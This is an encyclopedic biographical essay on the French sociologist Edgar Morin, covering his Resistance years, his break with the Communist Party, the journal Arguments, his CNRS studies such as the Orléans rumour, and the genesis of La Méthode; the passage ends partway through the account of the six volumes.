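# Edgar Morin (1921–2026): Resistance fighter, sociologist and philosopher of complexity

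## The Resistance, the Communist Party and the journal Arguments, 1921–1962

Edgar Morin (8 July 1921 – 29 May 2026) was a French sociologist and philosopher who spent most of his career at the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research. He is best known for "complex thought", his term for a way of thinking that connects what the academic disciplines separate and accepts uncertainty. He developed it in the six volumes of *La Méthode* (1977–2004). Earlier, he had fought in the Resistance and belonged to the French Communist Party (PCF), which expelled him. He continued to comment on public affairs past the age of a hundred. When he died, France's Ministère de la Culture praised him as an intellectual whom everybody knew, and the state held a ceremony for him at Les Invalides in Paris.

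### Family and first politics

Until the war his name was Edgar Nahoum. His parents were secular Sephardic Jews from Salonica, now Thessaloniki in Greece, who had settled in Paris. His mother had a heart disease and died when he was ten. Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales, in *Biography Edgar Morin*, report that her death left him with a feeling of absolute loneliness. They also repeat the story that he was born with the umbilical cord round his neck, seemingly dead, and first cried after half an hour of slapping. Morin can only have heard this from others, and most of what biographers say about his childhood comes from him. The French national library's page on the family, *Documents sur Nahoum (famille)*, lists a single book, Morin's own *Vidal et les siens* (1989), whose title refers to his father, Vidal.

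In 1936, at fifteen, Morin joined a group that sent help to the Spanish Republicans, which the Ministère de la Culture counts as his first political step. Two years later he joined the Frontist Party, a small left-wing pacifist party that opposed both Stalinism and Nazism. He therefore knew of the objections to Stalinism before he became a Communist.

At university Morin enrolled in philosophy, history, geography, law and political science at once, imitating Karl Marx. When the German army invaded in 1940, he fled, aged nineteen, to Toulouse, in the then unoccupied part of France. He finished his degrees in law and in history and geography there in 1942.

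### In the Resistance

In Toulouse Morin became secretary of an association for refugee students, and through it he met the writers Clara Malraux and Jean Cassou and the historian Jean-Pierre Vernant. After German troops entered the southern zone in November 1942, he moved to Lyon. There André Ulmann recruited him into the MRPGD, a Resistance movement of prisoners of war and deportees under Michel Cailliau. It later merged with the network of another former prisoner, François Mitterrand, the future president. Morin returned to Paris in 1943 and took part in the city's liberation in August 1944.

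Independent evidence covers only part of this. *Edgar NAHOUM*, a record in the Musée de la Résistance en ligne from a 2009 compilation on Haute-Garonne, the department around Toulouse, confirms that he was a refugee student in 1940, returned to Paris in 1943, worked for the MRPGD there and took part in the liberation. For the Toulouse period it mentions only "links" with the MRPGD and other organisations. A second record from the museum, on the Paris region, gives little more than an alias and a place of action. Neither mentions Lyon or Ulmann. The source for those is Morin's own late memoirs, on which Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales rely heavily in an article that also dates his death a month too late. The accounts also differ slightly, since the museum links him to the MRPGD in Haute-Garonne and the memoirs place his recruitment in Lyon. He may well have worked for the movement in both places.

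The two records establish the alias, as "Morin" in one and "Edgar Morin" in the other, but the accounts of its origin are anecdotal. He had chosen "Manin", after a character in one of André Malraux's novels. The Forward's *In the course of his 104 years, he resisted the Nazis* attributes the change to a typing error. In another version, he introduced himself as Manin at a meeting in Toulouse and his comrades misheard. Either way, he kept the name Morin for the rest of his life.

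Morin wrote in a 2019 memoir that joining the Resistance had freed him of a guilt, "imaginary or real", at being Jewish and motherless. He traced his distinction between surviving and living to the same period; living meant being ready to risk one's life. Although he wrote this in his late nineties about himself at twenty-one, it helps to explain why he found it so hard to leave the Communist Party, which he had joined in the same months.

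In 1945 Morin went to Germany as an attaché on the staff of the French First Army, and in 1946 he headed the propaganda office of the French military government. The writer and publisher Robert Antelme promised to publish Morin's account of the country. Morin's first book, *L'An zéro de l'Allemagne* ("Germany's Year Zero"), came out in 1946. It describes a defeated population living amid hunger and rumour, in a depression that he compared to sleepwalking.

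### A Communist, until 1951

By then he had been in the PCF for some years. Biographical sources disagree on whether he joined in 1941 or 1942. Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales write that he was already in the party when German troops entered the southern zone in November 1942, so he had joined by then if he remembered correctly. The date is hard to establish more precisely because the party was illegal and clandestine recruits left few papers. The claim that he was a member for six years cannot be right, since more than seven years passed between the end of 1942 and 1950, when he failed to renew his card.

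Morin joined the PCF because it was fighting the occupier and the Soviet Union was carrying most of the land war against Germany. After the war there were other reasons to stay, since an intellectual who left the party lost friends and a good part of his audience. Franck and Lorent, in *D'un communisme hétérodoxe à un désengagement savant*, describe an intellectual world that the party dominated even where people disliked it. The PCF drew legitimacy from its war record and won an unprecedented electoral victory in November 1946, and journals, whatever their politics, defined themselves by their position on Marxism. Franck and Lorent cite the political scientist Frédérique Matonti, who observed that French intellectuals joined the party by choice, in greater numbers than in other Western democracies, and that in the 1950s some of them were more orthodox than their Soviet counterparts.

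Morin left the army in 1946 and returned to Paris to work for the Communist cause, partly as an arts journalist. He belonged to the circle that met in the rue Saint-Benoît around the novelist Marguerite Duras and the writer Dionys Mascolo, and few of its members were docile. He began to distance himself from the party in 1949 because Stalinism had hardened after the war. The Forward singles out his outrage at the show trials. He let his membership lapse in 1950.

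The formal break came a year later over an article Morin had published in *L'Observateur*, an independent left-wing weekly that later became *France Observateur*. Morin said in 2022 that the party regarded the paper as an organ of the intelligence services. By that account, the party objected more to where he had published than to what he had written. The Jewish Chronicle gives a broader reason, that his views no longer fitted the party's Stalinism and anti-Americanism. The two explanations are compatible, since the party could have used the article as a pretext. The CNRS hired him at about the same time.

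### How a believer deceives himself

Eight years after his expulsion, Morin published the memoir *Autocritique* (1959). The title means "self-criticism", which Communist parties demanded from members who had strayed. In practice, this was a public confession of errors that the leadership had already defined. Morin reclaimed the term to mean regularly examining one's own beliefs, with no verdict fixed beforehand.

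The book's puzzle is his own case. He had known about the Moscow trials of the 1930s and had belonged to a party that denounced Stalin. He still remembered all this when he became a Communist, but he explained the terror as a product of Russia's backwardness and its encirclement by hostile powers. Once Hitler was beaten, he reasoned, those circumstances would disappear and the true nature of socialism would become clear. An intelligent person is better than a dull one at building such explanations, and each one makes the next easier. Once he was in the party, comradeship reinforced his belief. Objections from outside were seen as serving the enemy, and doubts from inside as a sign that the doubter, usually an intellectual, had not yet shaken off his class. No fact could count against the belief any longer, because there was already an explanation for every fact.

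Morin generalized from this experience in later books, where he distinguished a theory from a doctrine. The two may contain the same ideas, but people who hold a theory keep it open to outside criticism and will amend or drop it when the evidence goes against it, while people who hold a doctrine close it to criticism, prove it by quoting its founders and treat critics as opponents to be unmasked. Marxism could be held either way, which is why Morin could break with the party in 1951 and still spend the following decade arguing about Marx.

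One can object that a man who once explained away the Moscow trials might explain away his own conduct just as skilfully, and a memoir offers no check on that. Morin saw the difficulty. Pierre-Alexandre Delorme's *Edgar Morin et l'aventure du siècle*, a study based on Morin's papers at the publishing archive IMEC, quotes his admission in the second volume of *La Méthode* that his work, which he wanted to devote wholly to knowledge and humanity, bore at every moment the mark of his desire for recognition. Delorme also shows that Morin extended this self-criticism to his research. In a 1968 article, Morin wrote that a sociologist's relation to the thing he studies poses "a problem of permanent self-criticism", because the sociologist is part of the society he observes and tends to forget it. In 1981 he argued that people on the margins have a head start in thinking for themselves, but need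 self-examination to keep that independence.

### Arguments

Before he published the book, Morin had already tried self-criticism as a collective practice in a journal, *Arguments*. In *Ce qu’était Ragionamenti (1959)*, Franco Fortini (2017) recalled going to Paris in May 1956 for the Milan review *Ragionamenti* to meet four people with similar plans: the writer Colette Audry, the critic Roland Barthes, the sociologist Jean Duvignaud, and Morin. They agreed that the French group would publish *Arguments* and that the two reviews would exchange texts. Fortini wrote this in 1959, only three years after the meeting, so his account is stronger evidence than the reference works that date the journal’s start to 1954.

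Six or seven friends paid for *Ragionamenti* themselves, printed between 300 and 500 copies and never had more than about 150 subscribers. The journal aimed to offer well-informed criticism of contemporary Marxist thought, anti-Stalinist but not reformist, to readers in and around the parties of the left. Its editors wanted intellectuals to be independent of party leaders, and they rejected both direct political activism and the pose of the learned specialist. In *Il lavoro editoriale di «Ragionamenti» (1955-1957) e «Arguments» (1956-1962) attraverso il carteggio*, Fort (2026) uses ten unpublished letters between Fortini and Morin to reconstruct how the "twin" journals put together their issues and chose their essays, and finds a strongly political agenda that followed current events.

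The largest of those events, the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in November 1956, came after *Arguments* had been planned. It came six months after the meeting in Paris and only a few weeks after Barthes and Morin had met with some forty others in Milan to prepare the second year of *Ragionamenti*. The uprising therefore did not cause the journal's creation, as people sometimes suppose, and the crisis of Stalinism had already been going on all year. But it did bring the journal new contributors. Franck and Lorent record that the future literary theorist Gérard Genette left the PCF over Budapest and was contributing to *Arguments* in 1957. The Hungarian-born historian François Fejtö and the philosophers Kostas Axelos and Pierre Fougeyrollas also joined the group, and Axelos became, with Morin, its most visible figure.

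The editors published much that French readers could not easily find elsewhere, including texts by the philosopher Martin Heidegger, an article by his former student Herbert Marcuse, and work by the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács. They also translated Theodor Adorno, of the Frankfurt School of critical theory. Franck (2017), in *L’adornisme français des années 1950*, relies partly on the journal to contest the common view that France ignored Adorno until the late 1960s. Adorno complained to Morin that the journal had left out Max Horkheimer's name as co-author of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, an omission he found "rather painful", and the editors corrected it in the next issue. Another misunderstanding arose at the end of 1959, over a translation that the editors believed he had approved. Yet he also wrote to Morin that, as the son of a French mother, he would take special satisfaction in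 seeing his work find a home in Paris.

Later anthologies give an idea of the journal's range. In one volume listed in the IIRE library catalogue, Max Weber, Simone Weil and Kafka appear beside the American sociologist C. Wright Mills and the organisation theorist Herbert Simon. Another is titled "Marxism, revisionism, meta-Marxism", which fairly describes how most of the editors' thinking was changing.

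### The Algerian war

The journal was published almost entirely during the Algerian War (1954–1962), which divided Morin from some of his closest friends. In 1955 he helped lead a committee of intellectuals that opposed the war and called for negotiations. He also defended Messali Hadj, the veteran nationalist whose movement was losing a bloody struggle with the rival National Liberation Front (FLN).

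In September 1960, 121 writers, artists and academics signed a declaration on the right to insubordination, the Manifesto of the 121, in support of Frenchmen who refused to serve. Duras, Mascolo and Maurice Blanchot, all from the rue Saint-Benoît circle, were among them. Morin instead joined Barthes, Duvignaud and the philosopher Claude Lefort in signing a petition from the FEN, the federation of teachers' unions, which asked for a negotiated peace. Delorme notes that contemporaries thought it the weaker text because it was not explicit about insubordination. Morin thought the urgent danger was dictatorship, in France as well as in Algeria, and that quick negotiations were the way to prevent it. Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales call his position "consensual", which seems the wrong word for a choice that set him against Sartre, the surrealist André Breton and half of his own circle. The choice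 does fit his history, since he had once excused a dictatorship for the sake of a just cause and was wary of doing so again.

### Why the editors closed the journal

The crisis of *Arguments* began that same autumn, and letters that Delorme found in the archive show how those involved saw it. On 23 October 1960 Duvignaud sent Morin an affectionate but harsh letter, which Fougeyrollas, Fejtö and Axelos also signed. He wrote that Morin was overworked and no longer had time for the journal, and that the group, which was meant to create it together through real conversations, now farmed out every issue. The feeling that once held them together had been gone for almost two years, he wrote, and they had fallen back on special issues, "the slow death of journals", and were becoming sterile. In this letter the group first suggested dissolving *Arguments*.

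Duvignaud criticised the journal again on 3 December 1961. It had become too learned and too well documented, he wrote, and readers could find the same things in the *Revue française de sociologie*. He argued that they had won friends by taking positions, a kind of "controlled utopia", and asked what they had done with their youth. The complaint is striking because the pose of the learned specialist was one of the two things that the founders of the Italian journal *Ragionamenti* had sworn to avoid in their 1955 programme.

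In 1962 Morin announced the journal's end in a text entitled "Il faut savoir terminer une revue" ("One must know how to end a journal"), a play on the Communist leader Maurice Thorez's famous 1936 remark that one must know how to end a strike. He conceded that the group had drifted from its first project into encyclopaedism and had neglected events. The letters show that Duvignaud had pressed the criticism for more than a year, and that the first complaint was Morin's own absence. Delorme regards the closure as perhaps the best example of Morin's self-criticism in practice, but that is generous, since his friends had to start the criticism.

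Gil Delannoi (1984), in *Arguments, 1956-1962, ou la parenthèse de l’ouverture*, calls the journal an important parenthesis in a French intellectual world that was usually closed. He valued its friendly, open manner as much as anything it printed, because that manner put the refusal of dogma into practice. In his account, the group arrived at an ethic for intellectuals but never at a settled theory or politics, and it dissolved the journal when it recognised that the time for questions had passed. The letters, however, show that Duvignaud thought the journal had stopped asking questions, not that the time for them had passed. Delannoi is surely right about the missing theory, which Morin would spend much of the next forty years trying to supply.

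The Situationists, the small revolutionary group around Guy Debord, judged *Arguments* much more harshly. In December 1960 they announced that anyone who collaborated with the journal from 1 January 1961 could never join them. In a tract of February 1963 they taunted Morin that in fifty years people would know he had existed only from reading about him in the Situationists' own review. In the tenth issue of that review, they accused *Arguments* of "pseudo-critique", saying that its editors questioned everything in print without breaking with anything in practice (Internationale Situationniste, 1966). As evidence they cited what the two leading editors did next. Axelos published in *Planète*, a glossy magazine of speculative science and the occult, and Morin discussed the magazine respectfully in *Le Monde* and then joined the committee of a cultural association based in its offices.

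Behind their insults, the Situationists made a serious charge, close to Duvignaud's own, that openness without commitment ends as one more cultural product. Their other claim, that their boycott had brought the journal down, is contradicted by the dates. Duvignaud first wrote about dissolution two months before the boycott, and the malaise he described went back to about 1958. Delorme quotes no direct answer from Morin, only a more general remark from 1981 that the gamekeepers were shooting at him. Morin was ninety-two and still publishing in 2013, when the fifty years were up.

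## Sociology at the CNRS: mass culture, a Breton village and a rumour, 1950–1969

### A post without a doctorate

When the Communist Party expelled him in 1951, Morin had two first degrees and no doctorate. He had become unemployed a few years earlier and spent two years in libraries gathering material for a book on death. While he was still working on the book, the CNRS offered him a post, with the support of the philosophers Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Vladimir Jankélévitch. CNRS News' *The long intellectual journey of Edgar Morin* (2021) dates the offer to 1950. CNRS Images' *Edgar Morin (1921-2026)* says he joined in 1951 at the age of 31, but he turned 30 only that July. Both dates seem to come from Morin's own recollections, and he may have received the offer in one year and started in the next.

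The CNRS classed him as a sociologist but let him choose his subjects. He recalled in CNRS Le Journal's *Edgar Morin ou l’éloge de la pensée complexe* that it promoted him to *maître de recherche*, a senior grade, without a thesis, accepting his book on death instead. He eventually became an emeritus research director. A drawback of this freedom was that he never held a chair at the EHESS, the School for Advanced Studies in the Social Sciences in Paris, though he led a seminar there for twenty years. In a 2004 interview that Delorme quotes, he remarked that he had therefore trained no "disciplined minds".

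### Death and the limits of Marxism

*L'Homme et la Mort* ("Man and Death", 1951) starts from the contradiction that people dread death yet will die for their children or their country. Biology explains why organisms die but does little to explain a soldier's sacrifice, and a historian of religion can describe beliefs about the afterlife without asking how they relate to an animal's fear. Morin therefore read across biology, prehistory, history, psychoanalysis and poetry. He had little choice, since by his account the national library held only four works on death, all religious. The anthropologist Louis-Vincent Thomas, in a 1977 review that Delorme quotes, thought the book placed death exactly where nature and culture meet. The French Thanatology Society, which formed around Thomas, claimed the book as an inspiration.

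The research also loosened Morin's Marxism. In the party's Marxism, a society's economy was the foundation of its religion and myths. Morin could not explain beliefs about death this way, and came to think that they had "as much reality as the material and economic world". He compared the relation to a wheel that turns from the economy to the imagination, so that neither is permanently the foundation. CNRS News took this account from a lecture he gave in the week of his hundredth birthday, so it may be tidier than the process was. But it fits the dates, since he was writing the book when he let his party card lapse.

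### Cinema, stars and mass culture

Morin believed that myths shape societies, and he looked for those of modern people in the cinema and its idols in *Le Cinéma ou l'homme imaginaire* ("The Cinema, or the Imaginary Man", 1956) and *Les Stars* (1957). In *L'Esprit du temps* ("The Spirit of the Times", 1962), he extended this work to mass culture in general. Most French intellectuals despised mass culture as pure alienation, but Morin thought that a researcher could not judge it from outside. The sociologist Claude Fischler, who as a young man worked with Morin, once suggested not telling their colleagues that they were watching the European football championship. Morin answered that you had to experience mass culture yourself to understand it.

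Duvignaud, Morin's friend from *Arguments*, reviewed *L'Esprit du temps* in *L'Express* in June 1962 and called it the first book of its kind in France. He thought that as mass culture spread across the planet, it brought people back to the simple demands of love, death and happiness. Praise from a friend is weak evidence of the book's originality, but his summary shows how it followed from Morin's book on death.

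In 1960 the sociologist Georges Friedmann founded the Centre for the Study of Mass Communications (CECMAS) in Paris, with Morin and Barthes as close collaborators. From 1961 it published the journal *Communications*, which became known for its thematic issues. Africultures' *Centre Edgar Morin (ex Cetsah)* describes how the centre's name later changed with its interests. In 1973 it became CETSAS, a centre for "transdisciplinary studies" in sociology, anthropology and semiology, under Friedmann, Morin and Barthes. Politics replaced semiology in 1983 (CETSAP), and Morin directed the centre with Claude Lefort until Nicole Lapierre and Pierre Rosanvallon took over in 1990. History replaced politics in 1992 (CETSAH). The centre took Morin's name in 2008, but AuréHAL's research register entry *Centre Edgar-Morin* records that it closed or merged at the start of 2019.

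### The attack by Bourdieu and Passeron

In December 1963 two young sociologists, Pierre Bourdieu and Jean-Claude Passeron, attacked this line of work in Sartre's journal *Les Temps modernes*. They coined the mocking name "massmediologists" for writers who prophesied that the mass media were creating a new kind of human being, and they punned on the title of *L'Esprit du temps*. Their essay opens the Spanish collection *Mitosociología* (1975). Giovanni Bechelloni, who introduced the Italian edition, traced the ideology under attack to Morin's writings.

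They argued that the central terms were defined circularly. Mass culture was whatever the mass media transmitted, and the masses were the people whom the mass media turned into a mass by transmitting it. If a mass medium meant only one that reached a great many people, books would qualify, since no broadcast had matched the success of the Bible. Schools would qualify even more clearly, because they can repeat their message insistently and compel pupils to practise it. Yet the massmediologists counted popular novels and left out classical records that sold in huge numbers.

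Bourdieu and Passeron thought such vague terms made it possible to write about audiences without studying them. Nobody asked who was watching, with whom or how attentively. People read the sports page and the editorial differently, they argued, and the space a story takes up does not measure its effect. They wanted sociologists to start from real social groups and find out what each of them watched and read. They also suspected intellectuals of assuming that everyone else was as susceptible as they were. Readers of popular newspapers said they did not take the papers seriously, but the sociologists would not believe them. Bourdieu and Passeron compared the intellectual to Don Quixote, who smashes a puppet show to rescue the heroine while the rest of the audience, which had never been fooled, looks on.

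The most awkward charge for Morin was that the theory could explain anything, because he had described the same fault in his own Communism in *Autocritique*. The theory's users blamed the media for the behaviour of Johnny Hallyday's fans, the emptying of the countryside and public indifference to the Algerian War.

Morin later spoke of a "Bourdieusian fatwa", which expresses his anger but does not answer the argument, though there are better replies. Bourdieu and Passeron admitted at the outset that they were lumping together writers with different views, then accused those writers of assuming that whatever is true of one medium is true of all. The caricature also fits Morin badly in one respect, since he had attacked the moralists who looked down on popular entertainment. The documents they promised in their notes concerned the vocabulary and rhetoric of the massmediologists, so their essay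 was a study of intellectuals too. Their point about class is harder to answer. A theory in which the academic and the farm worker are equal before the television leaves out the difference that schooling makes, which Bourdieu spent much of his career documenting.

### Chronicle of a Summer

Morin had already begun to ask people about their lives three years before the attack. In the summer of 1960 he and the anthropologist and film-maker Jean Rouch shot the documentary *Chronique d'un été* ("Chronicle of a Summer") in Paris and Saint-Tropez. They linked a 16-millimetre camera to a prototype portable tape recorder to record sound and picture together. Students, factory workers, office workers and artists appeared as themselves. At the start, the two directors discuss whether anyone can be sincere in front of a camera. They then get the participants talking about their work, French society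 and whether they are happy.

Morin and Rouch also tested the film by showing the footage to the participants and filming the discussion that followed. The participants disagreed about how truthful it was. Some thought people had been performing, while others found certain confessions indecently intimate. In the last scene the directors discuss these reactions without settling the matter. The screening gave the participants a chance to dispute the result on camera, which questionnaire respondents don't get, though it could hardly prove the film true.

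The film won the prize of the international critics' federation, FIPRESCI, at Cannes in 1961. CNRS Images credits it instead with the grand prize of Critics' Week, but that event began only in 1962. The film came out in October 1961, and Rouch's label for it, *cinéma vérité*, became the name of a genre.

### Plozévet

The inhabitants of Plozévet, a commune in Finistère in western Brittany, also disputed Morin's account of them, and more angrily. The DGRST, a state agency for scientific research, had sponsored a large multidisciplinary study of the commune, which began in the early 1960s and which Morin joined in 1965. He stayed for months, or almost a year by some accounts, and worked with psychosociologists and the young historical sociologist Christian Topalov. Questionnaires dominated French sociology at the time, but Morin preferred to live among the people he was studying, interview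 them himself and keep a diary, which he published in 2001. He wanted to understand how an ageing rural society could coexist there with a modern one, which he saw above all in the young and their pop music.

His book, *Commune en France: La métamorphose de Plodémet*, appeared in 1967. Critics welcomed it, but the villagers recognised their home despite the altered name, felt that he had betrayed them and complained of inaccuracies. The quarrel spread to the DGRST and to other researchers, many of whom, Delorme writes, rejected Morin's whole idea of sociology. In 1968 Morin answered the villagers' complaints on a Canadian television programme, *Le Sel de la semaine*. The discussion showed that the villagers had misunderstood his sociological jargon and that he had misunderstood their allusions and jokes. His mistake was the more serious, because a researcher who relies on conversation needs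 to know when people are joking.

Morin was also teaching at Nanterre, in place of the philosopher Henri Lefebvre, when the student revolt began in 1968. As it unfolded, he tried to explain it in two series of articles for *Le Monde*, "The Student Commune" and "The Revolution without a Face". By July he had published a book on the events, *Mai 68: La Brèche* ("The Breach"), with Lefort and the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis.

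### The rumour of Orléans

Morin worked even faster in Orléans the following year, on what became his most famous investigation. *Return to Orléans* (Asseraf, 2024) reconstructs the case from police and state archives, which lets readers check Morin's account.

Orléans, 130 kilometres south of Paris, had about 100,000 inhabitants, of whom perhaps 400 were Jewish. In May 1969 a story spread that shopkeepers in the centre were drugging young women in fitting rooms and selling them into prostitution abroad. In some versions, a needle hidden in a shoe delivered the drug, or submarines carried the victims away under the Loire. In another, the police had found five women tied up in the back room of Dorphé, a shop owned by Henri Licht, a Jew born in Paris. No woman in the city was missing. The story was about six shops. Five had Jewish owners, and the sixth belonged to Marie-Hélène Lemsen, a Christian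 from Algeria who had recently taken it over from Jewish owners.

Licht first heard the story on 24 May and dismissed it as gossip among pupils at a girls' lycée. It soon reached maids, middle-class families and workers at the Renault factory. People harassed his staff in the street, and customers stayed away. On 30 May he went to the police and told them he suspected an organised campaign against Jews. The next day a parents' association wrote to the police asking them to look into the abductions, but did not mention Jews. A threatening crowd also gathered outside Dorphé on 30 or 31 May; Asseraf gives both dates.

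The police looked for a plot, on the far right and elsewhere, and found none. Their only material lead was an article in the 8–14 May issue of the magazine *Noir et Blanc*, claiming that police had found a woman bound and drugged behind a clothing shop in Grenoble. The magazine had lifted the story from a book on sexual slavery and did not mention Jews. The Grenoble police explained that a similar accusation against a shop there in 1963 had also been baseless.

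The rumour collapsed once people began to denounce it in public. A young Jewish teacher, Eliane Klein, alerted newspapers and organisations in Paris, and the prefecture urged the two local papers to speak out. Both did so on 2 June. Political parties, former deportees and antiracist organisations met on 4 June, *Le Monde* took up the story on 7 June, and more than three hundred people attended a public meeting the next day. By the second week of June nobody was repeating the rumour openly, and the shops' trade recovered during the month. The police ended their investigation in July, and nobody was prosecuted.

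Morin therefore studied a rumour that had already died down. In early July a Jewish community organisation, the Fonds Social Juif Unifié, commissioned the study and gave him 5,000 francs. He and five colleagues, Bernard Paillard, Evelyne Burguière, Claude Capelier, Julia Vérone and Suzanne de Lusignan, spent three days in the city. They did most of their research at a "sociological banquet", a dinner for informants, because Morin thought people spoke more freely at table than in a formal interview. He had used the same technique in *Chronique d'un été*. Each member of the team kept a field journal of personal reactions as well as observations, so that they could examine how their own feelings affected what they saw. Fischler, who was not on the team, told CNRS News that Morin had given it very precise instructions. He was a young journalist who read the book, investigated a similar rumour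 in Amiens in 1970 and later became one of Morin's main disciples.

*La Rumeur d'Orléans* came out that autumn. Morin called his approach "event-based sociology" because he believed that a crisis brings out conflicts a society normally keeps under control. He blamed the rumour on modernisation, arguing that city life, consumer goods, sexual liberation and the upheaval of 1968 had unsettled the girls of Orléans, who turned their desires and fears into a fantasy of abduction. He called the fantasy "pure" because no real incident had set it off. In his account, the rumour had two levels. The story people told in public was about fitting rooms and did not mention Jews, and only some of them went on to say that the culprits were Jewish.

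In a television interview, INA's *Edgar Morin explains the mechanism of the Orléans rumor*, he said that the story had been going round Paris and several provincial cities for seven or eight years, and that in a small town something fixed the accusation on the Jewish shopkeeper. In the book, he explained that the rumour was aimed at young Jews from Paris whom nobody could tell apart from other French people, rather than at old immigrants with foreign accents or newcomers from North Africa. He thought the image of a smart shop with a prison in its basement expressed a fear of strangers who do not look like strangers.

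The facts do not support this part of the argument, because three of the six owners did not fit Morin's description. Mendel Burtin came from Poland, Aaron Benatouil had recently arrived from Algeria, and Lemsen was not Jewish. Morin was also surprised that anyone should associate Jews with the traffic in women, although, as Asseraf points out, antisemitic writers had been doing so since the late nineteenth century. Jews had also long worked in the clothing trade, so the two associations were easy to combine.

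Other critics doubt that the rumour was as spontaneous as Morin believed. Chaumont (2012), in *Des paniques morales spontanées ?*, questions this using sources that Morin neglected. In Soulez and Froissart's *Rumeurs et emballements*, Pascal Froissart disputes the common idea that rumours exist before the media report them, using Morin's book as his main example. The *Noir et Blanc* article gives some support to this criticism, because it appeared about a week before the first traces of the rumour in the schools. The television interview shows that Morin knew the story was old and widespread. But he wrongly attributed its arrival in Orléans to schoolgirls' imaginations, when they could have read most of it in a magazine.

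Three days of research left little time to discover such mistakes. The political scientist Philippe Aldrin, whom Asseraf cites, objects that Morin did not separate hypotheses from findings and used evidence only to support a thesis he already held. Morin cited no academic work on rumours and did not define the term. He also assumed that men were less prone to sexual fantasy and so less likely to spread the story. Informants told the three women on his team different things than they told the men, but he gave the women's analysis less weight than his own.

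Readers can see some of this because Morin printed the field notes at the end of the book. De Lusignan wrote in hers that she was the only Catholic on the team. Morin corrected her in a note, saying there were three, and added that he had not told people in Orléans about his own Jewish origins. The six team members had therefore not found out which of them were Jewish, although they were investigating antisemitism for a Jewish organisation. The journals exposed the investigators' blind spots, as intended, but Morin does not seem to have changed his argument in response.

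Asseraf's main objection is that the word "rumour" turned racism into a problem of communication, with no one responsible for it. He does not accuse Morin of deliberately providing an excuse, since the police, the journalists and the victims had all helped to shape that interpretation. The prefect, Francis Graëve, had gone much further, suggesting that without an organised movement there might have been no antisemitism at all. Morin never denied the antisemitism, but he treated it as something the rumour had picked up as it spread through a disoriented town. The antisemitism proved more durable than his account implied. In 1981 Pierre Muller made a film about the affair, and according to Cinéma du réel's *Une Vieille histoire*, some people in Orléans were still saying that there was no smoke without fire.

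## La Méthode: how it was made, what it argues and what critics say

### The Group of Ten and the year in California

In December 1968, some months before he went to Orléans, Morin said that sociology was not enough and called for a "general science of man". He was speaking at a convention of Objectif 72, a socialist movement founded by the former minister Robert Buron. The biologist Henri Laborit spoke there too. Both speeches were so well received that Buron and his friend Jacques Robin, a doctor who ran a pharmaceutical company, decided to bring scientists and politicians together regularly. The four men started the Group of Ten, which first met over dinner in Robin's Paris flat on 12 February 1969 and continued until 1976. Chamak (2019), in *Science et politique*, reconstructs the group's history from Robin's papers and interviews with members.

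In the first year the members talked a lot about information theory and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Robin and Laborit thought scientists were best placed to solve social problems, and were even willing to recommend drugs for social control. Morin disagreed, according to Chamak, though in the 1970s he believed the life sciences could help people to flourish. She adds that some members took hypotheses for facts and jumped by analogy from one level of organisation to another, and critics later said much the same of *La Méthode*.

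In 1969 Jonas Salk, who had developed the first polio vaccine, invited Morin to spend a year at his biological institute in La Jolla, California. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod had recommended him. The only condition was that he learn, according to the Wikipedia article *Edgar Morin*. He read the cyberneticists Norbert Wiener, Ross Ashby and Heinz von Foerster, the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. *Edgar Morin et la complexité* (Gauthey, Dorne and colleagues, 2009) quotes Morin's later account, in which he said that some of these writers helped him turn the dialectic he had inherited from Hegel and Marx into a "dialogic", and that others freed him from thinking of causes and effects as a straight line.

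The reading also changed his mind about death. In *L'Homme et la Mort* he had predicted that science would conquer it, because biologists then believed that well-fed cells were practically immortal. He recalled in the interview *Edgar Morin construire des objets de connaissances* that by the 1970 reissue, the second law of thermodynamics had persuaded him that nothing can run for ever.

Back in France, he learned from the biophysicist Henri Atlan about "order from noise", the principle that random disturbance can sometimes make a system more organised. This set him against the molecular biology of the day. Its central dogma was that information passes from DNA to proteins and never back, and many biologists thought the characteristics of the whole organism followed directly from this. Robin remembered that Morin surprised the Group of Ten by calling this too simple and predicting that the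 genome would prove far more complicated. Marks (2019), in *Biology and complexity*, cites Morin's comparison of the molecular biologists to Columbus, who was looking for India and found America.

### Royaumont and *Le Paradigme perdu*

Monod did not take offence. In September 1972 he, Morin and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, a young biophysicist from Monod's laboratory, organised a conference on "The Unity of Man" at Royaumont Abbey, north of Paris. The philanthropist Cyrus Eaton paid for it. Social scientists had long stressed how much cultures differ, and the organisers wanted to find out what all humans have in common. One speaker gave the example that people everywhere quickly raise their eyebrows when they greet someone they recognise. Allen and Beatrice Gardner described how they had taught sign language to chimpanzees, which narrowed the apparent gap between humans and other animals.

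Morin gave a paper there, and the psychologist Serge Moscovici suggested that he turn it into a book. *Le Paradigme perdu: la nature humaine* ("The Lost Paradigm: Human Nature", 1973), whose title puns on *Paradise Lost*, criticizes people for thinking of themselves as outside nature even though they accept that they descend from apes and consist of cells. Morin thought Monod did the same in his bestseller *Chance and Necessity* (1970), which left man alone in an indifferent universe. He saw every human being as at once an individual, a member of a society and a member of a species. The brain made culture possible, but culture had also influenced the evolution of the brain, so neither biologists nor sociologists could explain it alone.

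Monod had private doubts about Morin. In *Edgar avait raison*, Piattelli-Palmarini and Fischler's interview published decades later, Piattelli-Palmarini recalls Monod saying that he had perhaps done Morin no favour by getting him invited to the Salk Institute, because Morin had discovered biology in his own way, rather vague and rather excessive. Piattelli-Palmarini agreed at the time but has since come round to Morin's view, citing the discovery that the environment can alter gene expression, sometimes for several generations, and the influence of gut bacteria on the rest of the body. He is not a neutral judge, since he co-wrote a 2010 book against the excesses of neo-Darwinism that reviewers criticised harshly. It is also fairly safe to predict that things will turn out to be more complicated, but Morin was right, and he made the prediction when many of the best biologists in France thought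 the essentials were settled.

### The six volumes

Morin decided to write *La Méthode* during a stay at New York University, and wrote the general introduction in September 1973. He planned one volume in four parts. The third, "The Becoming of Becoming", never got beyond a first draft, while the others kept growing. Morin said he had previously finished a book in about a year, and compared the change to moving from easel painting to frescoes. John Stewart, a biologist, and Gaston Richard, a student of animal behaviour who sent his comments from prison, helped him with the second volume.

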